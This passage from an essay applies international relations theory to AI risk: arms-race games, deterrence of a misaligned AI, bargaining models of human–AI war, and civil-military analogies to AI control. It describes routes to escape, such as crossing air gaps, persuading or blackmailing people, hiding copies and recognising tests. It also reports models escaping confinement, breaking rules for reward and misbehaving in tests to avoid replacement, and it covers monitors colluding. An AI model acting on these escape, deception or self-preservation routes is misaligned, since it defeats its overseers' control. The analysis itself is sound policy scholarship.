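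His argument matters indirectly for misalignment. If the first country to build AGI gains no decisive advantage, governments have less reason to hurry and laboratories can spend longer on safety. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also argues against a race, but from the opposite premise, that superintelligence would be decisive.

### If the adversary is the AI

Fearon writes that AGI could cancel the nuclear revolution only by giving certain powers to "its master". A misaligned system might have no master, in which case parts of his argument would no longer hold.

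The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter a state without a battlefield victory because every state has people and cities it wants to protect. A misaligned AI may have neither, and it might run on computers inside the country that would have to attack it. Its goals would determine whether anyone could deter it or bargain with it.

The difficulty of a disarming strike would also protect people less against an AI than against a rival state. A state that hopes to conquer a nuclear power has to worry about every surviving missile. An AI whose only goal was to avoid correction might leave the missiles alone, since a government would be reluctant to use them on its own territory. But a sudden takeover would still be difficult because it would be complex. The AI could not rehearse it, and many things could go wrong. Anyone who answers that a superintelligence would find a way is assuming whatever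 abilities the argument needs.

A gradual loss of control would not require such a plan. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that people could give up their ability to shape the future without any clear, dramatic moment. Giving it up might even feel convenient. Boudreaux modelled the process with Alvin Moon, a RAND mathematician who had earlier written with Geist about what superintelligent computers cannot do. The two projects are compatible because a system does not need unlimited intelligence to take over decisions that people willingly give it.

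Fearon argues that no missile shield will be perfect, because an attacker can look for another way in. People trying to confine a misaligned AI share the defender's disadvantage, because they have to block every way out.

Before their break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's models found a way out of a machine that software was keeping offline. This does not refute what Fearon and Weisiger wrote about air gaps, because such a machine is easier to get out of than one with no connection at all. But people have to maintain an air gap, and they make mistakes, as they did when a configuration error left Anthropic's models online during a test. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, is widely believed to have crossed an air gap on a USB drive. An AI might also persuade or blackmail someone into carrying its code across, which is close to the scenario for which Fearon had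 no answer.

AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 has less bearing on the limits Fearon describes. An AI system can try thousands of approaches to a formal proof because a computer can check each one, but nobody can try a disarming strike thousands of times. Better mathematics cannot overturn Arrow's theorem. It might break some codes, but Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a code is unbreakable if its key is random, as long as the message, kept secret and used only once. Recent results weaken any argument that a problem is beyond AI because it looks too hard. Fearon mostly avoids such arguments, though in places he doubts that AGI could do something because he cannot see how it would.

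The limits that collective choice imposes would constrain a misaligned AI less than they constrain a government, because they arise from people's conflicting aims and private information. Thousands of copies of one AI system might share the same aims and pool what they know, so they would have less to bargain over. The copies would still need chips, electricity and repairs. As long as people provide these, people have some chance to notice that something is wrong and stop supplying them.

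## Loss of control as a danger of an AI race

In the ordinary security dilemma, arming endangers a state only because its rival responds. A programme that might produce misaligned AI endangers the state that runs it even if no other state reacts. It also endangers the rival, because a system that escaped human control would not be confined to one country. A state that fears a rival's missiles can feel safer by building more of its own, but every new AI system carries some of this danger.

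AI safety researchers added loss of control to the theory of arms races before international relations scholars did. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of teams racing to build AI, in which each team could gain speed by skimping on safety. In their model, knowing more about one another's progress could lead the teams to take more risks. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues considered loss of control alongside the discipline's older worries about arms races. They argue that a country that races risks being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of what it builds.

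### The case against racing

A country in the race risks being overtaken because at most one country can win. Rendall and colleagues say little about this risk, but it matters to their advice because they doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. If American policy persuaded Beijing to try, the United States could lose a race it had started.

They describe several ways an AI race could lead to war. A race would speed up military automation, and a weaker nuclear state that was losing ground might hand its launch decisions to machines. A race would also make it harder to judge who was stronger. Inspectors can count missiles, but tests of AI systems are imprecise, and a secret cyberattack may already have disabled forces that a government relies on. Two governments could therefore go to war, each expecting to win.

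Rendall and colleagues, like Burdette and Demelash, see reasons to doubt that AI would lead to a preventive war, since policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take the same risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

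The argument about loss of control depends on two premises: that a capable system may be misaligned, and that racing makes misalignment more likely or harder to correct. To support the first, Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incidents in which models broke rules to get a reward. They also cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

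Some scholars argue that an AI race leaves less time for alignment research, draws staff and money away from it, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate. The least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 study found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

The evidence about racing is the weaker of the two. Most of those 72 projects were probably far too small to build superintelligence, and the claim that competition erodes safety rests largely on theoretical models. The article also cites Brundage's account of shrinking test periods, which is more direct evidence but concerns competition between companies.

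Rendall and colleagues see in China neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors have a stake in the story. Lawfare, for example, quotes a technology lobbyist who used the race with China to argue against letting American states regulate AI.

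In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in China for decades, notes that when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval before buying them. A government in a hurry to develop AI would surely have wanted the chips, though Beijing may have been protecting its own chip industry in order to compete later. Companies can also race even if their governments do not, and Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence.

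Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States should prioritise safety research, both on its own and with China, and avoid provoking a race. They are less confident about a moratorium, because states might not accept the monitoring it would need, and better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Sharing safety research is easier because no state wants its rival to lose control of AI. Washington likewise shared information with Moscow about locks for nuclear weapons because it did not want an unauthorised Soviet launch.

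This would reverse the security dilemma, since one state's safety measures would make the other safer. But the comparison is slightly too optimistic, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better weapon. Governments may therefore be slower to share alignment research than they were to share the design of a lock.

### A game between two states

A simple game shows how the danger of losing control changes a government's choice. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, but the outcomes are in the order that supporters of racing usually assume.

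If there is no danger of catastrophe, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if both had held back.

Now suppose that losing control would lower each state's payoff by 50, and that each state that races adds *q* to the probability of this. A state that races alone can expect 5 − 50*q*. If both race, the probability is 2*q*, and each can expect 1 − 100*q*. A state that holds back while its rival races can expect −50*q*, because it is also harmed if the rival loses control.

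- If the rival holds back, racing is better when 5 − 50*q* is more than 3, so when *q* is below 4%.
- If the rival races, joining in is better when 1 − 100*q* is more than −50*q*, so when *q* is below 2%.

| Risk added by each racer | Rival holds back: hold back / race | Rival races: hold back / race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 / 4.5 | −0.5 / 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 3% | 3 / 3.5 | −1.5 / −2 | Do the opposite of the rival |
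| 5% | 3 / 2.5 | −2.5 / −4 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

Between 2% and 4%, the game is Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each state wants to be the only one racing, so each has a reason to commit early and look unafraid. Above 4%, neither state needs a treaty, because racing would be a mistake even if the rival raced.

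That result depends on the second racer adding as much risk as the first. If the probability of catastrophe is instead *q* whether one state races or both do, a state whose rival is racing gets 1 − 50*q* from racing and −50*q* from holding back. Racing is then better by 1 however large *q* is, because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way. If the rival holds back, racing is still better only when *q* is below 4%.

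When *q* is above 4%, this version is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each will chase a hare if it expects the other to leave. Each state races only if it expects the other to race. At *q* = 10%, a state that holds back gets 3 if its rival also holds back and −5 if its rival races. A state that races gets 0 if its rival holds back and −4 if both race. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that its rival will hold back. At *q* = 5%, it should hold back only if it thinks that chance is more than two in three.

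*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses slightly different assumptions to calculate when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make the race a stag hunt. The author, who teaches philosophy, assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, but accepts in a comment that holding back might become the only stable outcome if a loser's system could cause one too.

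Whether joining a race is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how much risk a second racer adds. If the first superintelligence could stop all others from being built, only one system could go wrong, but a second racer may still add risk by making the first one hurry. If the second racer adds only a tenth as much risk as the first, joining a race stops being worthwhile once *q* passes 20%. Public estimates of the danger from AI do not help much here because they concern AI as a whole, not the risk that one more competitor would add.

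### When the states disagree about the risk

Suppose the United States believes that *q* is 5% and China believes it is 1%. China races whatever the United States does. If each state that races adds risk, the United States holds back, because by its own estimate it expects −2.5 from holding back and −4 from racing. Since the more worried state holds back, a government has a reason to seem less worried than it is.

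If the second racer adds nothing to the risk, the United States joins the race despite its fears, because its payoff is −1.5 if it races and −2.5 if it doesn't. One unworried state is then enough to start a race. Two worried states could also start one if each mistakenly thought the other was unworried. In either version, the United States would gain by convincing China that the risk is 5%, because both would then have a reason to hold back. But China might suspect a trick, since the United States would also gain if China alone stopped.

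The states may also disagree about whose system is safer. Suppose the United States thinks a Chinese superintelligence would escape control 10% of the time and an American one 2% of the time. If only the winner's system matters and joining the race gives the United States an even chance of winning, joining cuts the risk from 10% to 6%. With the harm from losing control set at 50, that reduction is worth 2, on top of the 1 that a state gains anyway by joining, so fear of losing control becomes a reason to race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning behind it in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who cannot all be right that their own company is the safest.

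### Formal models of a shared catastrophe

Tan, a finance scholar, reaches the bleakest conclusion of anyone who has modelled the race, that the risk of catastrophe gives a state no reason to let its rival deploy AGI first. In the model, the state that deploys first invests *I*. With probability π the system is aligned and that state wins a prize *V*, while the other wins little or nothing. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophic loss *D*. The expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a state comes first or second, so it does not affect which the state prefers. If coming second wins nothing, a state prefers to deploy first whenever *V* is more than *I*/π.

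If the investment *I* is 10 and π is 50%, a state deploys once the prize exceeds 20, whether the loss from a catastrophe would be 100 or a million. But if the loss would be 100, deployment is worth the risk only when the prize exceeds 120, because half of 120 just covers the investment of 10 and the expected loss of 50. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that waits survives, so a worse war gives it more reason to wait.

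The algebra is right, but somebody deploys in both of the outcomes it compares, and holding back together is not an option. Tan acknowledges this, describing a race already under way in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. This matches the two-state game when the rival is certain to race and a second racer adds no risk. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize will be as large as before. But they could slow it if they changed what each government expected the other to do.

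*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025), written for RAND, presents a model that allows both states to hold back. Racing improves a state's chance of coming first, but if either state races, both lose *c* to catastrophe. Suppose that coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, and that racing alone raises a state's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. Racing alone then gains a state 2, before subtracting *c*. If *c* is below 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 2, both states can stably hold back, but they can also stably race, because joining a rival's race adds no risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if joining did add risk.

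They also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round. States can then deter each other from cheating by threatening to race forever in response. The threat is strongest when AGI seems far off, because many rounds remain in which to carry it out. Cooperation based on this threat could therefore fail as AGI approaches.

Other authors have reached similar conclusions without the same assumptions. Katzke and Futerman call the race a "trust dilemma" and argue that any superintelligence powerful enough to be worth racing for is also dangerous enough to make the race self-defeating. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that adding misalignment and other cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

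### Could a moratorium serve a state's own interest?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad losing control would have to be for a self-interested state to pause work on superintelligence. In their model, a state that pauses runs no risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that races runs a 15% risk but has a better chance of winning. They count a safe win as 1 and the harm from losing control as *C*, so *C* = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

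One example is a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, at the lower of the two illustrated levels of technological uncertainty. If both pause, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises to about 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). That falls below 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6.

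On the same formulas, a state will pause while its rival races only if it fears catastrophe much more, with *C* above about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the game is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 each state pauses whatever the other does, because a state that pauses against a racing rival still wins about 18% of the time, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, since racing gives less of an advantage when luck matters more.

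Unequal states may behave differently. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader would then pause and the laggard would race, each regardless of what the other did.

The model's "pause" is an odd kind of moratorium, however, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, and the system is certain to be safe. In a real moratorium, both states would forgo superintelligence for as long as it lasted, with no guarantee that a safe system would follow.

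Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger as great, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new safety institutes. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not how large a geopolitical gain a government would give up to avoid the danger. Two co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Another, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote the article with Rendall, so the two papers are not independent.

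### Will governments count the danger, and can they check on each other?

All these results depend on how governments see the risk, and governments may discount it heavily. Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leaders also face elections, and the catastrophe may come after they have left office. If a government expects the catastrophe in ten years and discounts the future by 10% a year, a loss of 50 counts as about 19 today. In the two-state game, the risk at which racing alone stops being worthwhile then rises from 4% to more than 10%.

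Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They accuse Fearon of discounting the danger because superintelligence is hard to conceive of, and point out that viruses were too before modern medicine. This is a good answer to someone who puts the risk at zero, but it won't help a government decide whether the risk is 1% or 5%. Those two estimates lead to opposite policies in the game.

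A second objection is that no state can verify another's restraint. How much this matters depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma at *q* = 1%, a state gains 1.5 by secretly racing while its rival holds back. If inspectors would catch it half the time, the penalty must be more than 3 to deter it. In a stag hunt, neither state wants to race if its rival is holding back, so inspectors only have to reassure each state that the other is doing so, and at *q* = 10% rough evidence would be enough. Abraham and colleagues still think verification is essential, because in all their games a state that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

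Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that no rival is certain to race, and that a state can make a race less likely by holding back. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Their argument is plausible if Beijing is undecided, but it would be less persuasive to an American official who already believed that China had begun racing.

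### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Some people who take misalignment seriously still want to race. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States give up part of it to do extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) made a related case for staying ahead, based mainly on the danger that authoritarian governments would use AI for repression.

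The argument has some force. Researchers can learn more about aligning powerful systems when they have such systems to study, and those systems can do some of the research. A developer with a rival close behind may feel unable to stop. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader is more willing to pause than an evenly matched state, which supports this point.

But the lead has to be long enough for a useful pause. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 blog post, put the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold, which it equated to one or two years. Graylin puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two or three months. These figures measure different things, and the gap between models is the one that limits how long a pause can last. Theft could shorten it further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI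 companies were generally thought to have reached only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to keep out the most capable states.

Racing also reduces the time for safety research before a lead can add any. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Safety tests also lose much of their value, because a developer that cannot stop without falling behind gains little from learning that it should. Suppose a race gives the United States a six-month lead but brings superintelligence forward by two years. The race benefits safety research only if a month of work with the most advanced models is worth more than four earlier months. That might be true if AI systems did most of the research, but nobody has shown that it is.

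The leader must also choose to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, given how little interest it has shown in alignment. They add that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack before the United States won the race, and would then accept American terms or submit to disarmament with tolerable losses. A Chinese government that feared permanent subordination might see an American pause as its best chance to catch up.

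## Can theories of conflict and command apply to a misaligned AI?

Models of an AI race treat loss of control as a harm to states. A few writers go further and treat the AI itself as a party, borrowing theories of how governments deal with their enemies and their armies. Those theories assume that the other party consists of people, who have something to lose and can make promises.

### Deterrence without hostages

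A threat of punishment works when the target expects the punishment, values what it would lose and is within the punisher's reach. Gunitsky doubts that a misaligned AI would meet these conditions. The theorist John Herz wrote in 1957 that a "hard shell" of defended territory had defined the modern state until air power and nuclear weapons broke through it. Gunitsky writes that nuclear deterrence works because every country has since put itself up as collateral. A misaligned AI has no cities, people or industry to lose, and no public that would punish it for backing down. Gunitsky asks how anyone could have deterred the models that broke into Hugging Face, since they do not seem to have expected punishment.

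One reply is that people can threaten to switch the AI off, but Gunitsky argues that this threat works only on a system that values its own continuity. It is unclear whether an agent would have a survival instinct if its weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, can be moved to another server in moments.

Instrumental convergence partly answers this objection, since it gives a system reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. But any copy with the same goal can continue the work, so the threat of shutdown has to cover every copy. Hidden copies would therefore protect an AI much as hidden submarines protect a nuclear power. If overseers have an independent 90% chance of finding and deleting each copy, a single copy has a 10% chance of surviving, while the chance that at least one of 20 copies survives is about 88%.

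The threat of shutdown also fails to deter a misaligned system that expects engineers to replace or retrain it whatever it does, because it has little to lose by resisting. AI companies regularly retire old models. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that some models had misbehaved in tests to avoid replacement.

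Governments can also deter an attack by making it look certain to fail, which does not require threatening anything the attacker values. An AI system that expects its escape attempt to fail has no reason to try. But this kind of deterrence depends on the quality of the security behind it, and would not stop a system that had found a real gap.

### The bargaining model of war

American graduate courses in international relations assign Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*, more often than any other journal article. Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, since war destroys things that both sides want and both would gain by settling beforehand. He argued that anarchy, which realists had often blamed, explains why states are able to fight but not why they fail to find a deal that both would prefer.

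Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 40 to each side (half of 100, minus 10), so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40. One side's share can therefore be anything between 40 and 60. The range is 20 wide because the two sides together save 20 by not fighting.

Private information can eliminate this range. If one side puts its chance of winning at 80% and the other puts its own at 60%, the first will hold out for at least 70 and the second for at least 50, which add up to more than the prize. They cannot resolve the disagreement just by telling each other what they know, because a weak side gains by pretending to be strong, and a strong side may have to reveal its secrets to prove its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had contempt for Japan's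 forces. A historian whom Fearon cites suggests that Japanese secrecy may have been part of the reason.

A deal can also fail because one side cannot commit to keeping it. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. Whoever wins a war this year takes both, and each side loses 10 by fighting. One side has a 70% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance next year. If it fights now, it can expect 130 (70% of 200, minus 10). If it waits, its rival might hand over the whole prize this year, but would give up no more than 20 next year, because the rival could then expect 80 from war. Waiting therefore brings at most 120, so the declining side attacks. Both sides would have preferred to split the 200 into 140 and 60, since the rising side can expect only 50 from war now. But that split requires the rising side to hand over at least 40 next year, and it cannot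 bind itself to do so. Fearon concluded that preventive wars come from this inability to commit, not from the shift in power by itself.

He gave less weight to indivisible prizes, such as a throne. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over these are commitment problems too. Two claimants could toss a coin for the throne instead of going to war, but the loser might then fight anyway.

### Humans and AI at the bargaining table

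The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applied this model to AI systems that have goals that conflict with humanity's, can reason about an opponent's decisions and have roughly human-level power. They would not need a government to go to war, since they might fight as a faction in a civil war, perhaps in a weak state.

Goldstein argues that private information would be a worse problem between humans and AI than it is between states. A model's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win a war, humans and AI have never fought one, and nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its decisions. Many people may also refuse to believe that software could fight them. In the single-year example, humans certain of victory would demand at least 90, and an AI that gave itself more than a 20% chance of winning would rather fight than accept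 the rest.

Humans would also be the declining side, because AI systems keep improving. Goldstein is most worried about sudden jumps in ability, because Fearon argued in a 1996 paper that rational opponents may be able to bargain instead of fighting when power shifts gradually. However, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps result only from how researchers score the tests.

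Some disputes between humans and an AI would be about power. If the AI accepted an off switch, or humans let it improve itself, the side that conceded would be weaker in every later negotiation. Even a small concession would change what that side could demand next.

Goldstein adds a reason such a war might be hard to limit. Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often stop at conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Such limits are easier to keep if each side can respond to the other in kind. An AI may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in exchange for their own, and its data centres may be in human cities.

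Goldstein would try to make war less likely by capping improvements in AI, measuring its abilities better and perhaps giving AI systems a territory, for instance in Antarctica. Another proposal, adapted from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a price list matching each city to a cluster of computers. The territory and the price list would supply the hostages that Gunitsky says are missing. They might also make a misaligned AI less dependent on people, which would weaken the human side.

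*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models what humans would get from a peaceful bargain with an AI, which depends largely on how much the AI needs them. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, and for humans that could be less than they had before AI existed. In the model, an AI that does not care about people gives up no more than their cooperation adds to its output. If it could produce 90% as much without them, they would get at most a tenth of the resources. Humans could demand more by threatening damage, but if the damage they can do stays the same while the AI's output grows tenfold, the threat adds only a tenth as much to their share. Mohseni also shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such systems can have reason to hide their abilities whether or not they are aligned.

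The bargaining model is of little use at either extreme of AI power. Goldstein excludes AI systems far stronger than humanity because they would lose almost nothing in a war. Rendall and colleagues write that an escaped superintelligence "might itself become the hierarch", ruling over states instead of bargaining with them. A system still under its developers' control does not fit the model either. Its developers can pause it, copy it and test the copies, which no government can do to a rival's army. This would reduce the information problem, though less so if the system can tell when it is being tested.

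The theory here came from international relations, but people outside the field applied it to AI. Goldstein published the article in *AI & Society* and posted its introduction on LessWrong, crediting a comment thread there as a partial inspiration. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also cites Fearon, arguing that more capable AI agents may still fail to reach deals because of their incentives, not a lack of ability.

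### Civilian control of the armed forces

Gunitsky finds a closer match in research on how civilians control their armed forces. An army strong enough to defend a country is often strong enough to take it over. In the same way, the abilities that make an AI agent useful would also make its defection catastrophic.

Political scientists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different, as shareholders do with managers. Peter Feaver applied the idea to governments and generals in *Armed Servants* (2003). He uses "shirking" to mean doing what the armed forces prefer instead of what civilians want, for example by exaggerating how many troops an unwelcome operation would need. Officers decide whether to obey partly by judging whether civilians will notice and punish them. If shirking is worth 10 units to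 a general and civilians detect it half the time, the punishment has to be a loss of more than 20 units to deter it.

Feaver also holds that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers should advise against a policy they think is mistaken but then carry it out. Corrigibility researchers want something similar from AI.

Rulers who fear a coup take further precautions, which political scientists call coup-proofing. They promote loyal officers over able ones, divide the command and restrict communication between units. Their armies fight worse as a result. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how Iraqi units fought better late in the war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein relaxed such restrictions.

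Gunitsky calls safety measures such as sandboxes, which cut a system off from the outside world, the AI version of coup-proofing because they limit what the agent can do. The comparison can be extended to other measures. Stopping AI agents from messaging one another resembles dividing a military's command, and using a weaker but more trusted model to watch a stronger one resembles promoting officers for loyalty.

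But Gunitsky goes too far in saying that the trade-off between competence and loyalty "perfectly mirrors" the one between capability and alignment. A dictator distrusts able officers because they are best placed to seize power, and he has limited ability to change what they want. Developers can try to change a model's goals through training, and a model that follows instructions more reliably is often more useful.

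Monitoring can fail because the agents resist it. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) gives the example of China's Zero Trust system, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon the system in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

Monitoring can also fail because the monitors share the agents' aims. Suppose that aligned AI systems leave a fifth of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything and so tend to multiply faster. If monitors catch 80% of the misaligned systems and take half of what they have, misaligned systems lose 40% of their resources on average, which is enough to make them die out. In Mohseni's model, however, monitors drawn from the same AI population become less effective as misalignment spreads.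 With these numbers, the misaligned systems take over once they make up more than half the population.

Gunitsky's essay on dictators introduces an article in *Foreign Affairs* by Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier. They argue that a ruler who replaces officials with AI will come to depend on the engineers who maintain it, whose work the ruler cannot judge. In this article the possible traitors are the engineers, whereas in the earlier essay the possible traitor was the AI. A government might face both dangers at once if it cannot check the engineers who supervise its AI and they cannot fully check the AI.

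### How soldiers differ from AI systems

*Collections* (2025), a blog post on American civil-military relations, observes that laws restrain armed people only as far as those people collectively agree to be restrained. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Soldiers grow up in the society they defend and have families in it. An AI trained on human writing may have picked up some of the same norms as soldiers, but it has no relatives who would suffer under a dictatorship.

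Two publications from the research group Forethought examine what would happen if AI systems replaced the people leaders rely on. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that no single illegal order can cause a catastrophe today because officers and soldiers may, in narrow circumstances, refuse it, but that in an automated force, one hacker, insider or misaligned system could take control of a decisive share of the weapons. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators rely on other people to keep them in power, and that advanced AI would end this dependence.

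Torges proposes borrowing safeguards from nuclear command. Governments could authenticate orders cryptographically, limit how much of the force any one part of the network can reach, and require more than one person to approve an attack. Commanders have reason to accept the first two, which protect their own control, but they often resist sharing decisions.

People are also easier to replace. A government can dismiss a disloyal general because other officers can do the job. If only AI systems can do the job, the replacement will be another AI, possibly from the same company and with the same flaw.

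The ability to copy AI systems weakens the comparison most. Plotters in an army have to recruit people who may inform on them. If a plot needs 20 officers and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the plot stays secret only about 36% of the time. Twenty copies of one model would be more likely to make the same choice, so dividing command among them would protect less against a plot. Goldstein suggests using AI systems with many different designs, and cites Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot coordinate.

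Copying also gives overseers an advantage, because developers can test copies of a model in a thousand staged coups, which would be impossible with a human general. The results would be misleading if the model recognised the tests and behaved well only in them.

### Rogue AI as a threat actor

Defence planners prepare for particular kinds of opponent, such as states and terrorist groups. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who are affiliated with the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, wrote that a powerful AI outside human control could become a "novel class of threat actor". They argued that existing security doctrine overlooks this threat because it considers only human opponents. Like Gunitsky, they thought such an AI might be impossible to deter.

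Generous and colleagues draw their evidence from AI research on deception, persuasion and self-replication, and from AI companies' own safety policies. Planners do not need to be sure that a threat is real before preparing for it, and naming this one might at least lead to someone being made responsible for it. But Generous and colleagues also recommend that the defence establishment make far more use of the most powerful commercial models, which would give a misaligned model access to systems where it could do great harm.

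Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by military force, and warns that security professionals may dismiss such dramatic scenarios. Steckler advises safety advocates to focus on poorly controlled AI in today's armed forces, since many of the same solutions would reduce the more speculative risks. This is good advice about access limits and monitoring, but it is less helpful with a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist, because a planner who looks only at current failures would have no reason to suspect it.

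Treating a rogue AI as an enemy may also distract governments from people they can still deter. A company has offices, revenue and executives, and the threat of fines or prosecution can make it more careful before its models escape. Deterrence theory applies here unchanged.

### Which theory fits best

Principal–agent theory needed the least adaptation. It already describes a superior who depends on a more expert subordinate, and it does not require the AI to have a government or a territory. It also suits AI agents now in use whose users cannot check everything they do. But it offers little guidance once an AI no longer answers to anyone, because nobody can then dismiss or retrain it.

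Bargaining theory can still apply to a misaligned AI, as long as each side can help or hurt the other. Its calculations work for any two parties, but the theory does not explain how a large number of separate AI systems would come to act as one. Deterrence by punishment needed the most adaptation, since anyone using it must first find or create something that the AI would hate to lose.

All three theories take the other party's goals as given. Feaver can explain how civilians control generals without a theory of how generals acquired their preferences, and Fearon can explain a war over a province without asking why both states want it. With a misaligned AI, much of the problem is how it acquired its goals and whether anyone can change them. International relations scholars who use these theories still have to rely on AI researchers for that part of the argument.

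## Existential security as a third concept of security

Theories of deterrence and bargaining are mostly about the safety of states. Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that scholars should instead make the survival of humanity their central concern because of the dangers of AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. His work is the most developed attempt so far to change the discipline's idea of security in response to such dangers. It draws on an existing theory of how issues come to be treated as matters of security.

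### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Ole Wæver set out the theory of securitization in 1995 and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book. Someone with authority, usually a political leader, securitizes an issue by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something people value, so as to justify exceptional measures. Scholars call the thing under threat the referent object, which is most often the state. If the audience accepts the claim, the leader can take steps that people would normally reject, such as detaining suspects without trial.

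The number of deaths does not determine which issues get this treatment. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and the American government responded with two wars and mass surveillance. Road accidents kill more than ten times as many Americans every year, but no president has claimed emergency powers to stop them.

Wæver meant securitization theory partly as a warning. According to *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry 2023), other scholars wanted to treat poverty and the environment as security issues, and Wæver objected that they had not considered how "us and them" thinking would affect the politics of those subjects. Sears was more optimistic about using the language of security for a good cause.

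### Humanity in place of the state

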